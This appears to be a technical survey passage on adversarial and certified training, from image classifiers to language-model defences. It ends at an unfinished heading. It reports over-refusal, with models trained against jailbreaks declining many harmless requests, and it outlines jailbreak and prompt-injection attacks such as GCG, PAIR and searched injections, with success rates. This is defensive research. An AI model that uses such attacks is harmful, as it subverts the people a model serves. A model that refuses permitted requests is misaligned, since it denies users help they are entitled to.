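PGD can step outside the budget and then has to project back. The Frank-Wolfe method avoids this by moving part of the way towards a point that is already allowed. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, used it as the inner solver. Under the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k)),\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{c}{c+k}$$

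where c is a constant above 1. The new change is a weighted average of two allowed changes, so it can't exceed the budget. This saves little under ℓ∞, where projection is only clipping, but it helps with norms for which projection is harder.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that Frank-Wolfe training is about as robust as PGD training. Its main benefit is that the length of the final change to the image indicates how much the gradient signs varied between steps. They define distortion as the ℓ2 length of this change divided by ε√d, the maximum for an image with d values. If the signs never vary, every step moves toward the same corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and the distortion is 1.

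In the curved example with c = 2, the first step goes to δ = 0.1. The slope there is negative, so the second step moves to −0.033 and the distortion is 1/3. With a straight-line loss, both steps would end at 0.1. A low distortion is therefore a sign that a single step is unreliable.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts saw this warning during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. When catastrophic overfitting began around epoch 23, the distortion of two-step Frank-Wolfe attacks dropped sharply, although they fooled the network on only 16% of images. Measuring distortion could therefore detect the overfitting even when the attack was too weak to reveal it through accuracy.

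Their adaptive method uses this to set the number of steps K:

1. At the start of each epoch, measure the average distortion over a few batches.
2. If it is below a threshold, add two steps for the rest of the epoch.
3. If it is above the threshold, halve the number of steps.

High distortion means that the later steps have barely changed the attack, so training can skip some of them. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that their method trains about as fast as one-step methods and gives better robustness than several of them. They say it begins to close the gap to multi-step PGD training, so its contribution is to save computation.

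Wang and colleagues' FOSC, which also controls the number of steps, is the usual convergence measure for Frank-Wolfe.

### Learning the solver

PGD follows the same rule for every image. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) instead trains a second network to choose the attack steps, because all the inner problems in a training run share the same network and loss.

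They first checked whether a better solver would help. On MNIST, they replaced PGD's fixed step size with a line search, which shortens each step until it raises the loss enough. Accuracy under PGD with line search rose from 86.09% to 88.00%. The repeated searches were too slow for regular training, so they looked for a faster rule.

The learned solver is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It works as follows:

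1. For each number in the image, the solver reads the current gradient and its own memory of ten values.
2. It outputs a step for that number, and a projection keeps the total change within the budget.
3. After ten steps, an update to the solver's parameters raises the losses it reached, with more weight on later steps.
4. An update to the classifier's weights lowers the loss on the final attacked images.

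Every position in the image uses the same 120 parameters, so the solver is tiny. The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy across five attacks, using the worst of five training runs for each attack:

| Network and outer loss | PGD solver | Learned solver |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 40.75% | 42.89% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 45.94% | 47.23% |
| Wide network, cross-entropy | 45.13% | 45.98% |
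| Wide network, TRADES | 52.68% | 54.11% |

The gains are consistent but small, at 0.9 to 2.1 points, and training VGG-16 took 2.2 to 2.3 times as long. In the same time, PGD training could run about 23 steps instead of ten. Without a comparison to that longer PGD training, we can't tell whether the learned rule is better than searching for longer. Tuning PGD's step size might also recover some of the gain, as the MNIST experiment suggests.

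Xiong and Hsieh didn't test with AutoAttack, and all five of their attacks rely on gradients. They did try images made to fool other networks, which were far less effective than direct attacks. This is reassuring, but the gains are small enough that a stronger test could change them.

L2LDA, a larger learned solver, generates the attack with a convolutional network of about 500,000 parameters. In Xiong and Hsieh's comparison, training with it took over seven times as long per epoch as training with the recurrent solver and produced less robust models than ordinary PGD training. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to lower the accuracy of a published L2LDA model from 37.40% to 34.95%.

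Another approach is to keep the usual attack and learn only its settings. Teymourian and colleagues cite work by Nie and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to choose the step size.

### Training against several norms

A network trained against attacks in one norm can remain vulnerable to attacks in another. Maini, Wong and Kolter show this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, where an attacker may use a budget of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 or 12 in ℓ1. Their ℓ∞-trained network had 50.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks, which can concentrate a large change on a few pixels.

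Two simple methods train a model against all three budgets. Both run a separate PGD attack in each norm. Averaging then trains on all the results, while the worst-case method trains only on the one with the highest loss.

Maini and colleagues instead combine the norms within one attack, which they call multi steepest descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
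2. Take the step that would raise a straight-line loss most under each norm. For ℓ∞ this follows the gradient's signs, for ℓ2 it follows the gradient itself, and for ℓ1 it changes only the entries with the largest gradients.
3. Project each result into its own budget.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss, and continue from there.

The attack can therefore switch norms partway through. It needs one gradient per step instead of the three that separate attacks need, but it must evaluate the loss at each candidate.

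| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average over three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

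The last column counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm. Multi steepest descent scores 6.4 points higher than averaging on this measure, and its ℓ∞ accuracy is only 2.7 points lower than that of training on ℓ∞ alone.

The comparison with the worst-case method is especially useful because both methods approximate the solution to the same inner problem. If each attack found its exact maximum, the highest of the three would be the true worst case. The 12.1-point difference must therefore come from how the solvers search and how well each training run was tuned. Averaging has a different objective because it minimizes the sum of the three losses, which can fall even if one stays high.

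On MNIST, multi steepest descent kept 58.4% accuracy under all attacks, compared with 42.1% for the worst-case method and 34.9% for averaging. Nearly all networks from the tuning runs kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks alone. Many of those trained with separate attacks lost much of this accuracy under a gradient-free attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. Only a tenth of the worst-case runs stayed above 40% accuracy, while about 40% of the multi steepest descent runs stayed above 50% accuracy.

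Maini and colleagues tested on 1,000 images with ten restarts, using both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks but not AutoAttack. Because they used such a broad set of attacks, simple gradient masking is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 gain. The ℓ1 figures are less certain because, apart from PGD, the ℓ1 tests used only attacks designed to change as few pixels as possible, which don't use the whole ℓ1 budget.

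## What happens when training uses an upper bound instead of an attack?

Training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss produces networks that a verifier can prove robust on many images, but it lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the best of these networks classify about 54% of clean images correctly and are provably robust on about 35%. Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached 82.52% accuracy on clean images and 48.51% under AutoAttack, but its robustness is not proven. Training on tighter bounds often produces worse networks than training on looser ones. Adding a bound to a one-step attack can prevent catastrophic overfitting, but at the usual budget, ten-step PGD still produces more robust networks.

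### Interval bounds on a small network

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. The relaxation replaces the set of outputs the network can produce within the budget with a larger, simpler set, so the highest loss in that set is never below the worst case:

$$L(x+\hat\delta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\ \le\ L_{\text{bound}}$$

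The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It gives every number in the network a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and works through the layers in order. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new limits are

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2}+b\ \pm\ |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU layer, IBP applies the ReLU to both limits.

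Take a network with two inputs, each of which the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. Its hidden units are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a layer that Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, also use as an illustration. Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong class's score minus the correct one's is the sum of the two hidden units minus 3. IBP then runs as follows:

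1. Each input has centre 0 and half-width 1.
2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have centre 0 and half-width 2, so they lie between −2 and 2.
3. After the ReLU, both hidden units lie between 0 and 2.
4. The margin lies between −3 and 1.

A positive upper limit means that IBP can't rule out an error. In fact the margin never exceeds −1. The first hidden unit reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second is then 0. IBP treats the two units separately, so it allows both to be 2 at once. With two classes, the cross-entropy for a margin m is ln(1 + eᵐ), which gives:

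| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack that stops at (0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.13 |
| True worst case, for example (1, 0) | −1 | 0.31 |
| IBP | 1 | 1.31 |

### Training on the bound

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that gives, for each image, an upper bound on every wrong class's margin over the correct class. These bounds go into the cross-entropy loss, and training updates the network's weights to lower it. If all the bounds for an image are negative, no allowed change to that image can cause an error. This proof covers only that image, so the calculation must be repeated for each test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

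IBP takes little computation. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, put it at roughly two forward passes, one with the network's weights and one with their absolute values. Training is hard to keep stable, however, because the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. The budget therefore usually starts at zero and rises slowly, over 80 of 160 epochs in one common schedule.

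IBP's bound is very loose on an ordinary network, but training on it changes the weights until it becomes nearly exact. One IBP-trained network in De Palma and colleagues' experiments had 29.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and IBP alone proved a robust accuracy of at least 29.02%, so the true figure lies between the two. The range is far wider for a PGD-trained network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested a much stronger verifier on a PGD-trained network with 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. The verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

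Narrow intervals require strong constraints on the weights, which also make it harder for the network to fit the clean images. This is the main reason clean accuracy falls.

### Looser bounds, better networks

A tighter relaxation should reduce this cost, because it overstates the worst-case loss by less. Jovanović and colleagues found the opposite. They measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the budget. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation at a budget of 0.3:

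| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP for the inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first in five. In the sixth it lost by 0.7 points.

The comparison with hBox shows that the problem lies with the optimiser. On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP does. The IBP-trained network would therefore score at least 86.8% if certified with hBox, but training with hBox did not produce a network that good.

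Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Consider a correct-class score of ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For every w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible score is 1, and IBP gives exactly that. CROWN replaces the ReLU's lower edge with a straight line, either zero or the ReLU's input, depending on which fits better. Its lower limit on the score is 1 when w is zero or less, but equals w when w is positive. At w = 0.01, the limit is therefore only 0.01. The gradient favours raising w all the way to 1, although lowering it by 0.01 would restore the limit at once. (CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but not in this example.)

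The other proposed cause is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With IBP, the limits are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ and CROWN divide by the width of each interval, and these divisions compound from layer to layer. For three weight layers of 100 units each, the limits can become ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000, and such functions can have many poor local optima.

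The evidence for the first cause is better because the researchers tested it separately. They made a smooth, looser version of IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount. They also made versions in which the widening jumped up and down but never exceeded that amount, so these were always tighter than the smooth version. At one setting, the smooth version reached 73.4% certified accuracy. A version with few jumps did better, at 78.3%, but accuracy fell to 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps and to 24.9% with three hundred times as many.

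Margin-loss attacks showed a similar pattern in the earlier comparison by Gowal and colleagues. They found more errors on finished networks, but training with them produced less robust networks. An inner solver can estimate the worst-case loss more accurately at the current weights and still give gradients that lead to worse weights.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, averaging the loss over slightly different weights should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, prove that averaging over Gaussian noise makes the loss continuous and flattens its local optima. Their practical version approximates this by averaging the gradients from two randomly perturbed copies of the network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network gave:

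| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| MTL-IBP, a mixture of PGD and IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| CROWN with smoothing | 67.88% | 54.91% |

Smoothing adds 1.75 points to CROWN's certified accuracy, but CROWN beats IBP by almost eight points even without it, so the paradox doesn't hold in every setting. Balauca and colleagues used a strong verifier for every network, while Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used in training. The smaller budget probably matters as well.

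At 8/255, smoothing did not help CROWN, the tighter bound, on a three-layer network. CROWN scored 22.19% with a gradient-free form of smoothing and 22.97% without it, compared with 25.72% for ordinary IBP training. CROWN also takes too much computation to use on the seven-layer networks that give the best results. IBP still underlies most certified training, according to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026).

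### Between an attack and a bound

More recent methods keep IBP but reduce its influence by combining it with an attack. SABR applies IBP to a small part of the allowed region:

1. Run PGD to find a harmful change.
2. Place a small box around the attacked image, inside the allowed region. Its half-width is a fraction τ of the budget.
3. Compute the IBP loss for that box, and update the weights to lower it.

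In the two-input example, suppose τ is 0.2 and PGD finds the worst case at (1, 0). The box then covers x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. IBP gives an upper limit of −0.6 on the margin and a loss of 0.44, which is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.31 than the 1.31 IBP gives for the whole region. If the attack stops at (0.5, 0) instead, the loss is 0.26, which is below the true worst case. The quality of the attack therefore still matters, and a low SABR loss doesn't guarantee a low loss in the rest of the region.

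MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP training. In the example, α = 0.1 and an exact attack give a loss of 0.41. The sum can fall below the worst-case loss, so guaranteeing robustness requires running a verifier on the trained network. This has become practical because verifiers that split the allowed region into smaller parts can prove robustness where IBP alone fails.

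### Results under the same conditions

Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned each of them. They trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 throughout:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
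| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and eleven in clean accuracy. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points higher, though its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. This may be because a larger region needs tighter control of the intervals, which leaves less room to relax the bound.

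Mao and colleagues point out that SABR slightly beats PGD training under attack at 8/255, but their PGD baseline is weak. De Palma and colleagues got 40.14% under AutoAttack from a similar seven-layer network trained with PGD-10, and an improved form of adversarial training reached 42.48% in the benchmark. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes the best certified networks as having a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than those trained to resist attacks.

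Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures can mislead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran 300 trials per method and setting to map the whole trade-off. Some of their results on CIFAR-10 are:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% |
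| SABR | 2/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.18% | 35.27% |

They conclude that progress at the larger budget has stalled. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, has the highest certified accuracy of these three at 8/255, although the differences are within the variation between seeds. The attack's settings, such as its number of steps and budget, were among the most important for SABR.

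All these certified accuracies are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field, so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images for tuning, the results at 2/255 were worse across the whole trade-off. Training on fewer images may account for part of that drop.

### Adding a bound to a one-step attack

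De Palma and colleagues asked whether bounds could improve robustness to attacks, without trying to prove robustness. When they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, training collapsed about halfway through at a budget of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding a bound with enough weight prevented the collapse at both budgets.

In a network this deep, the weighted sum in MTL-IBP is hard to control, because the IBP loss is enormous at the start. Suppose the attack loss is 2 and the IBP loss is 10¹⁰. With α = 0.1, the sum is about a billion. A far smaller α would fix this, but the bound would then have almost no effect once its loss had fallen. Exp-IBP multiplies the losses instead:

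$$L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

With the same numbers, the product is about 19. De Palma and colleagues also tried ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute, needing only one extra forward pass. It multiplies the widths of the input intervals by the absolute values of the weights, layer by layer, and ignores the ReLUs. In the two-input example, the input widths of 2 become 4 at both hidden units and 8 at the output, while IBP gives an output width of 4.

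They then trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs, with N-FGSM as the attack for ForwAbs. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
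| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

N-FGSM collapses at the two larger budgets, and ForwAbs prevents this. At 16/255, ForwAbs prevents the collapse even though IBP can't certify any image on the resulting network. So limiting how much the intervals grow is enough to prevent the collapse, even when they remain too wide to prove robustness.

The gap to multi-step training narrows mainly at large budgets. Exp-IBP with a one-step attack beat PGD-5 at all three CIFAR-10 budgets, but PGD-5 is a weak baseline at 8/255, where even N-FGSM does slightly better. At that budget, PGD-10 beats N-FGSM with ForwAbs by more than two points. IBP training clearly beats PGD-10 only at 24/255. For comparison, a network that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. De Palma and colleagues also tuned the bounds for accuracy under AutoAttack,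 which considerably lowered clean accuracy.

The bounds helped less on harder data. On CIFAR-100, they prevented the collapse but left the network less robust than PGD-5 training did, and on a PreActResNet-18 they also did worse than ELLE's curvature penalty. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM alone didn't collapse at 12/255, but adding MTL-IBP made some runs collapse.

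## Does the choice of attack matter in the same way for language models?

The choice of training attack matters for language models in much the same way as for image classifiers. In a 2026 experiment, a model trained on fixed attacks resisted attacks of the same kind almost perfectly, but a stronger search for attacks succeeded on 89% of test examples. Searching for new attacks throughout training reduced that rate to 29%. But the evidence is weaker than for images. Text has no agreed perturbation budget and no standard test like AutoAttack, so two papers can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

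### A different inner problem

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a step along it almost always ends at a point that no text produces, so an attacker who needs real text must choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

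Attacks on language models also have a different goal. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, but an attack on a language model has to produce a harmful reply. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email to take over a model that is working for someone else.

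In the jailbreak setting of Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, the attacker looks for the change δ to a harmful request x that most raises the probability of a particular harmful reply ŷ. The outer update then lowers

$$\log p(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p(y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p(y_b\,|\,x_b)$$

where y is a refusal and y_b is a good answer to a harmless request x_b. The last term keeps the model from refusing everything. As in BETA training for classifiers, attacker and defender have different objectives. The attack can also miss errors, because making one harmful reply unlikely doesn't rule out the others.

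The limit on how much an attack may change the input is harder to define for text than for images. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 leaves a photograph recognisable, but no single number separates rewordings that keep a request's meaning from those that don't.

### Searching text, embeddings or activations

The best-known search over tokens is the greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG). It uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, then runs the model on many of them to find the best. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Other attacks, such as PAIR, use a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target model's replies. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026)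 describes both approaches as needing too much computation for efficient training.

Continuous attacks avoid the search by running a version of PGD on the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues cap the change to each token's embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two average-length embeddings at right angles are 141% of that length apart, so a change this small can't turn one into the other. The allowed region therefore contains many points that aren't text and leaves out most real attacks. Unlike the relaxations in certified training, this region gives no upper bound on the worst case, so only experiments can show whether training on it protects against real text.

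Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses PGD to find these changes under an ℓ2 budget. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) runs the attack for 16 steps and applies it to the embeddings and three later layers at once.

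*MixAT* (2025) lists what training a model with seven billion parameters takes with each method. R2D2 comes from *HarmBench* (2024), which also introduced a widely used set of harmful test requests. CAT is Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous method, and MixAT applies continuous attacks on top of rephrased requests:

| Training | Where the attack searches | GPU time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
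| R2D2 | tokens, with GCG | 128 A100-hours | $192 |
| CAT | embeddings | 13 A100-hours | $20 |
| MixAT | rephrasings and embeddings | 8 A100-hours | $11 |
| LAT | activations | 1.7 H200-hours | $8 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | all but activations | 16 H200-hours | $80 |

Discrete training with R2D2 takes about ten times as many attack passes as continuous training with CAT, and the GPU times also fit that factor. One R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as many passes as one CAT attack (2,570 against 20), but R2D2 runs fewer attacks. *HarmBench* describes 500 updates that each refresh eight of 180 stored prompts, which comes to about 10 million passes, compared with 1 million for CAT's 780 batches of 64. Xhonneux and colleagues put the difference at a factor of 299, but their total for R2D2 assumes 2,000 updates on batches of 256.

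### Fixed attacks and fresh ones

The most direct comparison of training attacks concerns prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that inserts instructions into training documents with a fixed template, and replaces the template with a PAIR search against the current weights. For each of the 19,157 training examples, an attacker model proposed injections over 240 tries, a judge model scored the replies, and training used the best injection. This required about 4.6 million replies, and the run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

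They tested the models with three attacks that training hadn't used. Two are searches with up to 800 tries per example, and the third, PISmith, trains a separate attacker model against each defence and then gets ten tries. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, so lower is better:

| Training | Fixed attacks | Genetic search | Tree search | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
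| Fixed attacks, DPO loss | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched attacks, DPO loss | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched attacks, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The defences in the second and third rows look about equally safe when tested only with fixed attacks, with the weaker defence slightly ahead. Image classifiers trained with FGSM similarly looked robust when tested only with FGSM.

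The last row changes the outer update. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, raises the probability of a good reply y_w relative to a bad one y_l, while holding the model near a reference copy of itself, π₀:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w|x_{\text{ref}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l|x_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and x_inj is the attacked input. DPO also gives the attacked input to the reference copy, so x_ref = x_inj. The reference copy has no defence and tends to follow the injection, so DPO keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training should remove. SecPO gives the reference copy the clean input instead.

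For a given example, the two losses change the model's weights in the same direction, but SecPO has a stronger effect when the injection swayed the original model. Suppose the injection shifted that model's log-odds by 30 towards the bad reply. With β = 0.1, as in the paper, SecPO gives the example 1.9 times as much weight as DPO does at the start of training. By the time the bracketed term in DPO's loss reaches 5, DPO has almost stopped learning from the example, and SecPO gives it 18 times as much weight as DPO does. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) also keeps an existing attack, in this case a continuous one, and gives harder examples more weight.

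Chen and colleagues also tried continuous attacks with the DPO loss, but rejected them because fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after this training, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed attacks. That test can't settle which training is more robust, because training on searched attacks also did slightly worse on it, at 2.3%, but was far more robust under the stronger tests. The damage to general ability is a better reason for caution. In the worst case, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46.5% to 25.9%.

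### Protection against unseen attacks

R2D2 was an early example of robustness carrying over unevenly to different attacks. In *HarmBench*, GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

*MixAT* makes the pattern clearer by testing several methods on the same 40 harmful requests. Its rephrasings come from PAP, a set of persuasion strategies. For half of the training batches, MixAT rephrases the request and then searches for the worst change δ to the new embeddings, with an ℓ2 length of at most ε. For the other half, it applies the continuous attack to the original request. DualAT, a simpler variant, alternates between rephrasings and continuous attacks without combining them. Success rates on Zephyr-7B were:

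| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| LAT | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| PAP rephrasings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

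A model trained on GCG remains vulnerable to rephrasing, and vice versa, just as image classifiers trained under one norm are vulnerable under another. Combining the attacks in one search also beats alternating between them, as it did for norms, but the evidence is weaker here. MixAT leads DualAT by three of 40 requests on this model and by five on Llama 3.

The seven tests leave out other ways of asking. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, had a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position, generate prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful reply. They then trained on these prompts with continuous attacks added, a method they call DAT. Their tests used Llama-3-8B and 100 harmful behaviours:

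| Training | GCG | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The MixAT paper reports an overall success rate of 15% for MixAT with GCG on the same base model. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods searched well around each training prompt but had too few kinds of prompt. Similarly, image classifiers gained more from extra data than from extra attack steps. The fourth row shows that broad data isn't enough without an inner solver. However, DAT's advantage is partly due to the test, because the generated prompts in it come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data, while for the other methods they are an unseen attack.

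Training on more prompts still doesn't cover the different ways a reply can begin. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found that a DAT-trained model usually refuses at the start of its reply but often goes on to help if the reply already begins by complying. When a model is trained on a fixed refusal, the loss depends only on its predictions along that refusal. They prove that, if the model's predictions at different points can vary independently, two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does.

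This method has the attacked model write its own reply, then trains it to match, at each word, the predictions of a frozen copy that was given the original request. On two models, the best of all attacks succeeded less often than with DAT. Classifiers have no close equivalent of this problem, because they give their whole answer at once.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so robustness figures mean little without a measure of over-refusal. *MixAT* measures over-refusal with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zephyr-7B answered 98.8% of them before adversarial training, but only 33.6% after training with R2D2, 50.8% with CAT and 74.0% with MixAT. MixAT's relatively good result didn't carry over to other models. Llama 3, for example, answered 98.0% before MixAT training and 40.0% after.

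This loss barely shows up on standard ability tests. R2D2 scores 56.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.2% without a defence. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that these tests usually omit the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model refuses mainly when that formatting is present. They also found that R2D2 and their own models often reacted more to the phrasing of a request than to its content.

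Some of the differences between methods therefore reflect how readily a model refuses. A version of LAT with a different penalty for preserving ordinary behaviour answered 93.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. DAT's gain seems less likely to come from extra refusals, because on Llama 3 it answered 46.4% of harmless requests in Hu and colleagues' version of the test, the same share as CAT.

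Prompt injection seems to allow a better trade-off, because the model should ignore the injection and complete the user's task, and its reply to the same document without the injection shows what the right answer is. Chen and colleagues found almost no change in average accuracy across six ability tests (46.9% before training and 47.5% after). On AgentDyn, a test of 60 tasks that models complete using tools, Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7% both before and after training, although a test this small could miss a moderate loss.

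### When attackers adapt

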